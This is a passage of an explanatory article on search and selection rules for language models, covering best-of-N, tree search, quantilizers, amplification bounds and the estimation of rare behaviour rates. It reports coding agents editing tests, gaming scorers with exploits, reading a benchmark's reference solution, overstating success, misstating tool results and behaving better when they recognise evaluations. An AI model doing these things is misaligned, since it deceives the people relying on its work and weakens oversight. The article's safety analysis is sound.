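# Selection rules designed to keep language-model search within trained dispositions

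## What are these selection rules meant to preserve?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a weighted list of possibilities. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of existing text, then train it further to be more useful and less inclined to deceive, help with crimes or cheat at its tasks. Someone chatting with the trained model usually gets a single sampled response. In coding agents and systems for scientific discovery, the model often writes many candidates, a separate program scores them, and a selection rule decides which one to use.

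Selecting the highest-scoring output can undo some of the model's training. A developer who reads single samples learns what the model usually writes, but the user of a search receives whatever scored best, which may be something the model almost never writes. Researchers have therefore proposed selection rules that give up some of the power of search to keep rare bad behaviour rare. These rules are meant to preserve the model's *trained dispositions*, meaning how it tends to behave after training. For comparing rules, these dispositions are the model's probabilities over outputs in a given context.

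### Proposer, scorer and selection rule

The *proposer* is the language model that generates the candidates, which can be whole answers, steps of an argument or computer commands. The *scorer* ranks them. It can be a reward model (a second model that predicts human ratings), a program that checks proofs, an estimate of how promising unfinished work is, or a suite of software tests. The *selection rule* determines which candidates the proposer generates, which are kept and which one the user gets.

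*Best-of-N* is the simplest arrangement. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, it independently draws N responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. When N = 1, this is ordinary sampling from the model.

*Beam search* selects among unfinished texts. Lecture slides from CMU (2025) describe it as keeping a few options open at each step, so that a good completion is not dropped merely because it starts with an unlikely phrase. The textbook version scores candidates by the proposer's own probability, but a designer can use a reward model instead. *Tree search* also works on unfinished texts and can return to a branch it had left. It repeatedly picks a promising node, has the proposer extend it, and scores the extension. Various formulas exist for picking the node. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024)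 group all of these methods as search at inference, which does not change the model's weights.

An agent acting on somebody's computer cannot always return to an earlier state. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore chose among actions before running any. At each turn, one model proposed four or eight commands, a second model picked the one most likely to make progress, and only that command ran.

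### A rare output and a search that finds it

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test suite pass. In 999 of 1,000 samples the agent works on the code, and in the remaining one it edits the tests. The scorer runs the suite and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The 1-in-1,000 rate is invented, but *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to tests, fixtures and expected outputs among the shortcuts available to coding agents.

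Safety training may well have brought that rate down from something much higher, but it seldom brings the rate to zero. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, and training only shifts those probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling from safety-trained models eventually produced at least one harmful answer to significantly more queries, without any special prompting to break the models' safeguards.

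How often best-of-N returns the edited tests depends on N and on how often the agent solves the task honestly. The calculation below assumes that the rule breaks ties at random when several candidates pass.

| Candidates (N) | Agent never solves it honestly | Honest solution in 1 of 1,000 samples | Honest solution in 30% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
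| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.3% |

On the easy task, search is nearly harmless, because honest passes outnumber dishonest ones by 300 to 1 and more sampling doesn't change that ratio. On the impossible task, only the edit can score, so a large enough N is almost certain to return it. (Best-of-N can never make any output more than N times as likely.) The protection on the easy task is also fragile. If the scorer counts tests passed, and honest solutions usually miss one or two while the edit passes them all, search returns the edit whenever it is sampled.

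### Two departures from trained behaviour

In this example, search has made a rare output common and has favoured an output whose score is wrong. Either effect can occur without the other. An agent that finds a correct but unusual fix once in 1,000 attempts will also deliver it far more often under best-of-N, which is why people use search.

The *true reward* is what the designer wants, in this case working code. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect score that stands in for it, in this case a passing test suite. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls, because selection favours outputs that the scorer overrates.

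A scorer can be very accurate on average and still allow this. Huang and colleagues measure a scorer's quality by its squared error, averaged over the proposer's own outputs. The test suite in the example is wrong by a full point on one sample in 1,000. If it is right on all the others, its average squared error is only 0.001, yet on the impossible task best-of-1,000 selects a wrongly scored sample 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N gets worse once N passes a critical threshold. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then declined as N grew, while the proxy reward stayed high. They did not measure whether safety-trained behaviour survived.

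*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) audits searches in which a model repeatedly edits the best programs so far, and reports a rare result that was also an error. On a task that called for scheduling 300 transactions, the top program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three, and the scorer accepted it. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with such a program as their best, but taking the best result across many runs selects one of those three. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. Removing the exploits reduced one search method's apparent advantage over independent sampling from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. Again, this is evidence about the validity of task scores, because nobody had shown that training made the exploit rare.

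Errors can also be common from the start. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and a hidden second suite that combined the same features. Nearly all agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests, whether it used tree search, kept the best version so far, or revised its work sequentially and returned the last version regardless of score. So the selection rule cannot have caused most of that gap. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an agent that honestly tries and fails to make features work together also produces a gap. But some cases are almost certainly reward hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of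 test inputs.

Selection rules based on the proposer's probabilities are meant to catch its rare errors, and can do little about the errors it makes routinely.

### Is sampling from a conditioned model the same as maximising?

If the trouble is always taking the top-scoring output, one might instead ask the model for an output *given that* it scores well. Alignment researchers discussed whether these two approaches differ in a forum exchange. It was prompted by an essay against building agents that exploit adversarial inputs, which are inputs a scorer rates highly by mistake.

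One side compared good planning to image generation, which combines a model of what plausible images look like with a classifier for what the user asked for. If the system maximises the classifier's score without the model of plausible images, it produces noise that the classifier wrongly scores as a match. By this analogy, a plan chosen only for its score would also score well without being a good plan.

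The reply was that conditioning is itself a kind of maximising, with a charge for straying from the model. Let M(y) be the proposer's probability of output y and u(y) its score. Choose a new distribution Π to maximise

E_Π[u] − KL(Π‖M),

where the first term is the average score under Π and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under Π of log(Π(y)/M(y)), a measure of how far Π has moved from M. Writing Z for the sum of M(y)e^{u(y)} over all outputs, the expression equals log Z minus the divergence of Π from M(y)e^{u(y)}/Z. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best Π is therefore proportional to M(y)e^{u(y)}. Ordinary conditioning has the same form, except that it multiplies M(y) by 1 where the condition holds and by 0 where it fails.

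The mathematics is right, but it does not give the equivalence, because it describes a maximum over *distributions* and a search returns a single output. Another participant illustrated the difference with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, writing a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Drawing five essays and keeping the most positive will probably give a reasonable essay. Scoring every possible string for positivity, with a penalty for being improbable, and taking the highest may well give the word "good" 600 times over. There are so many natural essays of that length that each has a minute probability, while there are few monotonous strings, so one of those can score higher than any single natural essay. Sampling from M(y)e^{u(y)} would nearly always give a natural essay, because together the natural essays hold most of the probability, whereas maximising the same formula gives only the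 highest-scoring string.

The defenders of the distinction seem to be right on this narrow question, but the distinction protects less than they might hope. With a pass-or-fail scorer and random tie-breaking, best-of-N is conditional sampling, as long as one candidate passes. As the table above shows, conditioning on a pass keeps the odds between honest solutions and edited tests exactly as training left them, but changes the odds between editing the tests and failing honestly. On a hard task, an honest failure may be what the training was meant to produce. A participant in the exchange raised the general form of this worry, which is that the consequential cases involve conditioning on something extremely unlikely, and the usual arguments against maximising may apply again there.

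Another disagreement was about whether a capable system could avoid maximising. Some held that people choose plans by grading them and taking the best, and that any very capable AI would have to do the same. Others held that a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the most attractive is not searching all possible plans for the one that would impress them most. For selection rules, the difference is one of degree, because a search can cover anything from five essays to every possible essay.

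### The families of rules, and how to test them

The simplest rules cap the number of candidates, so rare outputs have fewer chances to appear. Satisficing rules accept any candidate that clears a threshold and stop looking for a better one. A quantilizer draws at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the proposer's distribution. Regularised rules penalise candidates that are improbable under the proposer. Step checks apply a safety classifier to each partial answer or proposed action as well as to the finished result. Output restrictions limit what the proposer can write.

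All of these rules sacrifice some capability. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a crude quantilizer that samples about 1/q times and returns the top output. The paper notes that a single draw from a model of good human behaviour, the most cautious setting, is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic but equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry.

A designer can also repair the scorer instead of changing the selection rule. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the grading program rebuilds the agent's software from source and runs it under an account that cannot write the reward file or read the expected answers. If the grader also supplies its own clean copy of the tests, editing the tests does not raise the score, so search does not favour it. Such repairs are worth making wherever possible, but they cover only the flaws somebody has thought of. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with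 Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models given only the task description could game the scorer in 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, or 16%.

A fair test of a selection rule has to measure the rate of unwanted behaviour, task performance and computation on the same runs. A rule that always returns the first draw would add no unwanted behaviour, but it wouldn't improve task performance either.

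The rate of unwanted behaviour is the hardest to measure. An agent that edits tests in 1 of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 samples without doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query produces the behaviour, then uses the growth of the largest probabilities to forecast risk at up to a thousand times as many queries. This method extrapolates over the number of queries, but best-of-N increases the number of samples drawn for one query.

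Computation is easier to measure, but researchers often count proposals when they should count tokens. Oved and colleagues found that one proposal in an evolutionary search used about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, because its prompt includes earlier programs. Comparisons at equal numbers of proposals had therefore given evolution about six times as many tokens. With equal token counts and the exploits removed, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons.

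Few studies report all three quantities, but Bhandari and colleagues do for best-of-N at each turn on 89 terminal tasks. Their weaker proposer's pass rate rose from 47.5% to 55.2% with eight candidates, and the stronger one's rose from 73.3% to 76.7%. Depending on the setting, the agents and selectors together wrote 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as the baseline. A judging model checked every passing attempt for reward hacking, including test edits, and flagged 0.9% at baseline and 0.7% under best-of-N.

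That is encouraging for modest search with a scorer that is a capable language model and does not simply run the tests. But the baseline figure is based on four cases, too few to rule out a moderate change in either direction. In one of the flagged runs, the selector was clearly responsible. It picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, and over the following turns it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

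## How far can choosing among a model's own samples change its behaviour?

Best-of-N returns one of the proposer's samples, so it cannot produce a behaviour that none of those samples shows. This limits how common search can make a rare behaviour.

Let *p* be the probability that a single sample shows the behaviour in the context at hand. One sample avoids it with probability 1 − p, and N independent samples all avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence

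P(selected output shows the behaviour) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N ≤ Np.

Np adds up each candidate's chance of being bad. It counts a batch with two bad candidates twice, so it can overestimate the chance that a batch contains a bad candidate but never underestimate it. For the coding agent that edits tests in 1 of 1,000 samples, the ceiling is 1 − 0.999^N, the same as the rate already given for a task it never solves honestly. This is about 9.5% at N = 100 and 63% at N = 1,000. Np is 10% and 100%, so at 1,000 candidates it no longer rules anything out.

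This argument doesn't depend on the scorer, so the ceiling is the same whether the scorer is good, broken, or built to reward the behaviour. A designer who distrusts the scorer can still rely on the ceiling if p is actually small.

### Where the behaviour ranks

Best-of-N reaches the ceiling only if the scorer ranks the behaviour above everything else the proposer writes. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given output. If all possible outputs are arranged from worst score to best along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, then sampling the proposer amounts to picking a random point on the line. Best-of-N picks N points and returns the output under the rightmost one. All N points fall to the left of a position t with probability t^N, so best-of-N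 returns an output whose stretch runs from a to b with probability b^N − a^N.

The table applies this formula to a behaviour with p = 0.1%, assuming that all its instances are adjacent in the ranking.

| Share of outputs that score higher | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 0.003% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.06% | under 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

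With 100 candidates, best-of-N favours roughly the top 4.5% of outputs and makes everything below them rarer than in ordinary sampling. If 1% of outputs score higher than the behaviour, its rate rises at first as N grows and then collapses, because a large batch nearly always contains something better. Search therefore guards against a behaviour that the scorer reliably marks down. But a designer rarely knows how the scorer will rank something the proposer almost never writes, so the top row is the only safe one to plan for.

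### Amplification factor

The *amplification factor* of a selection rule is the largest factor by which it can multiply the probability that the proposer gives any output. Best-of-N can multiply an output's probability by at most (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p, where p is the proposer's probability for that output. This limit is below N when N is more than 1, and approaches N as the output gets rarer. At N = 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand output can become 632 times as likely, and a one-in-a-million output more than 999 times.

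*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) leads to the same limit using Rényi divergences, a family of distance measures with a parameter α that gives large probability ratios more weight as it grows. The paper calculates the divergence for best-of-N as log(N^α/(α(N − 1) + 1))/(α − 1). As α grows without limit, this tends to log N, the logarithm of the amplification factor.

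If a selection rule has amplification factor A, a behaviour with probability p under the proposer has probability at most Ap under the rule. This cap applies to every behaviour, including those nobody thought to test for. Quantilizers have a similar cap, with 1/q in place of A.

### KL divergence, and what it can hide

Research on best-of-N more often reports KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the same ratio instead of taking its largest value. On the line from 0 to 1, best-of-N makes position u more likely by a factor of Nu^(N−1). The average logarithm of that factor is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u), and the average of log u for the rightmost of N points is −1/N. This gives the standard formula

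KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100 it comes to 4.6 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers have used as an equality, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the higher-scoring output with probability 1 − 1/2^N, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The gap arises because most of the candidates are duplicates. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is negligible for long texts that the model would hardly ever write twice. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", the bound was already loose at about 20 candidates.

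With that correction, best-of-N appears to change the proposer less, which is reassuring when KL is used to judge how much of the proposer's general ability survives. KL suits that purpose because it is an average, and ability is mostly a matter of average performance. It is less suited to judging changes in rare behaviour.

Suppose some selection rule raises one behaviour from one in a million to 1 in 100 and leaves everything else in proportion. The divergence is

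0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats.

Best-of-2 can at most double the rate of any behaviour, but it can move the distribution by up to 0.19 nats, more than twice as far as the other rule did. The other rule made one behaviour 10,000 times as common. Its KL is still small because that ratio applies to only 1% of outputs, so it adds little to the average.

Best-of-N can also make a rare output much more likely while adding little to the KL divergence from the original model, as one of Beirami and colleagues' examples shows. The model has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. At N = 100, the divergence is 1.41 nats, compared with 1.39 without the rare output. So making the rare output nearly a hundred times more likely adds about 0.02 nats.

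A KL figure alone only weakly limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If a designer knows only that a rule's divergence is 3.6 nats, a one-in-a-million behaviour could have become as common as about 31%. Knowing that the rule is best-of-100 lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000, because best-of-N can multiply a behaviour's probability by at most N. Further safety training also helps far less under a KL guarantee. If training cuts the behaviour's original probability from one in a million to one in ten million, the best-of-100 limit also falls tenfold, but the limit at 3.6 nats falls only from about 31% to about 26%.

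### What the ceiling takes for granted

The p in the formula is the probability in the context the proposer faces, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and the sampling settings. Developers usually have an average over many prompts instead. An average of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every prompt carries a 0.1% risk, in which case best-of-100 can raise the risk to 9.5% on each. It could also mean that the model always misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, in which case search adds no risk, but no selection rule can prevent misbehaviour on that one prompt by choosing among the model's samples.

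The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p grows, so variation in p across prompts can only lower the average ceiling. Inserting the average p therefore gives a valid ceiling for the average over the same traffic. That ceiling doesn't apply to individual prompts or to a different mix of tasks. This matters because people tend to use search on hard problems, where the model may well take the shortcut more often than it did in the developer's test set.

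Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in a deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. If each query is sampled once and query i produces the behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one occurrence across all queries is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). With N samples per query, each factor is raised to the power N. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but while Np is small, a tenfold error in p also produces a tenfold error in the ceiling.

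The ceiling also depends on every candidate coming unaltered from the proposer, under the conditions in which p was measured. Designers can easily break this requirement, often for good reasons, by raising the sampling temperature to get more varied candidates, asking for ten different approaches in one prompt, or having a program splice two candidates together. An evolutionary search shows the proposer its earlier high-scoring programs, so each new proposal is still an unaltered sample, but it comes from a context with its own p. If an early program contained an exploit, the proposer may be much more likely to write another.

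If each of N candidates has at most probability p of showing the behaviour, the probability that at least one shows it is at most Np, even if the candidates depend on one another. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies only if they are independent.

N must include every candidate behind the final choice. A team that runs best-of-10 on 12 machines and keeps only the top result has run best-of-120. The ceilings accumulate when a task involves many selections in a row. If p is already large, this kind of ceiling offers little protection.

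### How consistently do safety-trained models refuse?

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much refusals vary between samples. Four fairly small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B) answered each of 876 harmful requests from two standard safety benchmarks 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling, and the temperature sets how much randomness there is. At temperature 0, the model always takes its most probable next token. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

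For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label. Gemma was the most consistent. With five samples per request, labels differed for 5% to 12% of requests even at temperature 0, and for about 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

Some of these flips are only between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowers the average share of requests that flip from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips also come from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical texts. For the two models whose answers a second judge also labelled, keeping only the answers on which both judges agreed cut the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%.

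Larsen's results illustrate why p must be defined for each context rather than for a model as a whole. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. Of the 112 copyright-related requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. At least one answer fully complied in 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model. In the median pairing among those 454, about half the answers fully complied, so finding one would not require a search.

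Larsen recommends matching the number of test samples to the temperature, with one at temperature 0, three at low temperature, more at higher temperatures (at temperature 1, three reached only about 95% agreement with the full set), and ten when pooling across temperatures. These numbers come from Llama 3.1 8B alone. They are also the numbers needed to find a model's *usual* answer to a request, but anyone running a search needs to know about its unusual answers. If a model refuses ten times out of ten, its compliance rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and after twenty refusals out of twenty it could still be as high as 14%.

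Testing a search takes far more samples. To keep the ceiling on the failure rate at 1% with 100 candidates, the chance p that a single sample fails must be at most 1 in 10,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 samples from the same context without a failure. In general, it takes about 3N/ε samples without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that best-of-N fails at a rate of at most ε.

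### Rates in ordinary use

Benchmarks of harmful requests are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, has some of the best figures available, taken from OpenAI's own traffic. They used another model to grade about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking from March 2026. The table gives some of their rates and the ceilings these imply for best-of-N on the same traffic.

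| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 turns | Ceiling, N = 10 | Ceiling, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 322 | 3.2% | 28% |
| Claims to have finished work it has not done | 259 | 2.6% | 23% |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 207 | 2.0% | 19% |
| Assists with violent wrongdoing | 16 | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Gives unsafe assistance with self-harm | 3.7 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

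The ceilings are averages and assume the worst possible scorer. That assumption may be nearly right for false claims of success, because a scorer that reads only the final message is likely to rate "all tests pass" above an honest account of what went wrong. Serious misuse is much rarer to begin with, and fewer scorers would reward it.

These rates come from a sample that left out business customers, the developer interface, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files. The rates also shifted from week to week within a single deployment.

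The same study shows how wrong an estimate of p can be when test conditions differ from real ones. Before looking at GPT-5.4's behaviour in use, Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would show various behaviours by having it continue real conversations from an earlier model's deployment. Most forecasts were reasonable, but the one for "calculator hacking" was far too low. In this behaviour, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2. They attribute most of that 21-fold error to differences between the simulated and live environments. A designer who trusted the forecast would have set N about 21 times too high.

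Conventional tests will also underestimate p if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 identified about 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5% of those from real use.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research group Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions. In a public dataset that supplied some of them, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening or bypassing a check on its work, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. One user accounted for almost half of the severe bypassing cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for the agent to break. A session can include hundreds of actions, so the p for a single action is presumably much lower than these per-session rates. Dividing a rate by the number of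 actions would not give a reliable p, because the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over the actions.

Newer models may misbehave less often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Np is small, halving p, the chance that a single sample misbehaves, only offsets a doubling of N, the number of candidates.

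### Estimating very small probabilities

The worst behaviours are probably too rare to appear in any of these samples. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to turn up in a simulation of 1 million. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events testers had almost no chance of observing will happen regularly at the scale of public use. Best-of-N increases that scale further, since a million queries with 100 candidates each give the proposer 100 million chances to produce such an event.

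*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. One alternative is to break the rare event into a chain of less rare ones. Researchers define a score that rises as the output approaches the behaviour, find a level that, for example, one sample in ten exceeds, concentrate sampling on the cases above it, and repeat. Six such stages would reach a probability of one in a million without requiring millions of samples.

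Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a staged method of this sort to ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimate the probability that a random prompt leads to severe resource consumption. They generate the prompts from an artificial distribution with the help of a second model. The ceiling for best-of-N depends instead on how often repeated samples from a single prompt show the behaviour.

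## Does considering fewer candidates keep search safe?

Capping the number of candidates limits how common best-of-N can make a rare behaviour, however the scorer ranks them, but it also limits how often best-of-N finds a good answer. This trade-off is fairly easy to describe when a search makes one choice per answer. Most agents and tree searches make many choices per answer, and a small cap at each step then protects against some harms far better than others.

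### How many candidates should best-of-N draw?

Huang and colleagues bounded the true reward that best-of-N loses relative to a better way of answering the same prompt. With constants and logarithms dropped, and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most about

C/N + √N × ε.

Here ε is the scorer's typical error, the square root of its average squared error on the proposer's own outputs. The *coverage* coefficient, C, measures how far the proposer is from the better way of answering. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better way to its probability under the proposer, averaged over the answers that the better way gives. If the proposer solves a problem a quarter of the time, and the better way is to give only its correct answers, then each correct answer becomes four times as likely, so C = 4.

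The first term reflects the risk that none of the N samples is good, and the second reflects the risk that selection favours the scorer's mistakes. The √N comes from how much best-of-N can amplify an output's probability. It multiplies each output's probability by a factor w, which averages 1 over the proposer's outputs and never exceeds N, so w² averages at most N. The average error on selected outputs equals the average of w times the error over the proposer's outputs, which is at most √N × ε by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

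With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the sum is about 0.43 at N = 10, 0.14 near N = 86 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. At 10 candidates, nearly all of the loss comes from missing good answers, and at 1,000 nearly all of it comes from the scorer's errors. The sum is smallest at N = (2C/ε)^(2/3), a value that varies a lot from prompt to prompt.

| Prompt | C | ε | Best N | Loss at best N | Loss at N = 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
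| As above | 4 | 0.01 | 86 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Proposer solves it once in 400 samples | 400 | 0.01 | 1,857 | 0.65 | over 1 |
| Scorer's error is ten times larger | 4 | 0.1 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

A designer rarely knows which row applies. C depends on how often the proposer solves this problem, and measuring ε requires the true rewards of the proposer's answers. The scorer is used because those rewards aren't available. Huang and colleagues warn that the point where more sampling starts to hurt may be impossible to know, especially for a single prompt. A theorem shows that, under certain conditions, true reward has at most one turning point as N grows. This helps a little, because there is at most one peak to look for.

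Finding that peak from existing data is also hard. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates performance by reweighting stored responses according to their rank. At large N, only responses near the top of the ranking receive much weight. On GSM8K, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256.

The bound also describes a worst case. The coding agent from earlier solves its task honestly in 30% of samples and "solves" it by editing the tests in 0.1%. The scorer's ε is √0.001, or about 0.03, so at N = 1,000 the second term is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out best-of-N failing every time. But best-of-N returns edited tests only about 0.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues proved that the loss does grow as √N × ε on some problems, so that term can't be improved in general. They could, however, replace C/N with e^(−N/C)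 when the better way of answering makes no output more than C times as likely as the model does, which is true of the pass-or-fail example. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, this lowers the best N from 86 to about 22 and the loss from 0.14 to 0.05.

Their experiments also suggest that the right cap depends heavily on the scorer. When the smallest of four reward models scored 8,192 candidates per problem, Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, was 5.6% less accurate on GSM8K than with a single sample. With the largest reward model, it was 13.1% more accurate.

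Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N using a different measure of success. They count how often the selected answer beats an ordinary sample from the proposer, and measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks two ordinary samples wrongly. By that standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule using the same samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N still causes reward hacking. The error term in their bound grows in proportion to N, so if the scorer misranks 1% of pairs, the bound guarantees nothing once N reaches 100. Huang and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm that controls caution separately from N.

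The results above concern answer quality, and the N that maximises quality may be far too large for safety. In the worked example, the best N was 86, at which the frequency of a 1-in-1,000 behaviour could rise to as much as 8.2%. Keeping that frequency below 1% limits the search to 10 candidates, where the loss could be as high as 0.43.

### How do caps combine over many steps?

Consider an agent that chooses among four commands at each of 20 turns. Let p be the highest probability, in any state the agent reaches, that one sampled command is unsafe. At each turn, the chance that the four candidates include an unsafe one is at most 4p. Adding up the turns gives

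P(any unsafe step) ≤ 20 × 4 × p = 80p.

If p is 1 in 10,000, this is 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for an agent that runs the first command it samples. So for this kind of harm, choosing at every turn raises the risk by no more than a factor of four.

Selection among four candidates can make each step up to four times as likely, given the steps before it. These factors multiply over a sequence, so a particular 20-step sequence can become up to 4^20 times as likely, or about 1.1 trillion. Only very improbable sequences can rise that much, but a sequence of ordinary steps can still go from rare to common. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and at each one the proposer has a 50% chance of taking the plan's next step. Without selection, it completes the plan about once in a million runs. If the scorer always ranks the plan's next step highest, choosing among four candidates takes that step 94% of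 the time and completes the plan in 27.5% of runs.

The 80p ceiling applies to harms that happen in a single step, such as deleting a backup or editing a test. Other harms come only from the whole sequence, such as copying out a confidential database through many small queries that are each reasonable. No single command is unsafe in these cases, so p is zero and the limit that applies is 4^20, not 80p.

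A harmful command may be very unlikely in most states but likely once the agent has found an administrator's password. The 80p ceiling holds only if p also covers that state, and search may reach that state far more often than the proposer would on its own.

A designer can choose how often to select as well as how many candidates to draw. The table compares three ways of using 80 candidates on a 20-step answer. Each candidate is a full answer in the first row, a block of five steps in the second, and a single step in the third.

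| Selections per answer | Candidates at each | Text written, in full answers | Ceiling on any unsafe step | Largest amplification of one full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 1,600p | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 400p | 160,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 80p | 1.1 trillion |

Frequent selection among a few candidates takes little compute. It is the best of the three against single-step harms but by far the worst against harmful sequences. Capping the number of selections or the depth of a search helps with sequences because it lowers the exponent.

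The same multiplication makes step-by-step search useful. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a target distribution can make no single step more than twice as likely than under the model, yet make some H-step answer 2^H times as likely. Sampling whole answers could then take about 2^H attempts, while choosing step by step with exact scores for unfinished answers takes a number of attempts roughly proportional to H.

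Tree search needs a different count because it can return to an earlier point and try again. With b continuations per node, the number of possible nodes at depth d grows as b^d. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits this growth by keeping at most W partial answers at each depth. Once a depth is full, the search extends only partial answers at that depth or beyond. To produce N complete answers of at most D steps, the basic version generates at most WD + N steps. With W = 4, D = 20 and N = 16, that is 96 steps, so the probability of generating any unsafe step is at most 96p. An optional feature makes room for more varied answers by deleting the partial answers most closely related to each finished one, which raises the limit to (N + 1)WD + N, or 1,376 steps. Xu and colleagues introduced the width cap to save computation and measured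 accuracy and token use rather than safety, but any hard limit on generated steps also limits the probability of an unsafe one in this way.

### Does the proposer's prior restrain tree search?

Many tree searches also use the proposer's probabilities directly. The usual formula, PUCT, became standard through AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. At each node, the search visits the option a with the highest value of

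Q(a) + c × P(a) × √n / (1 + n(a)).

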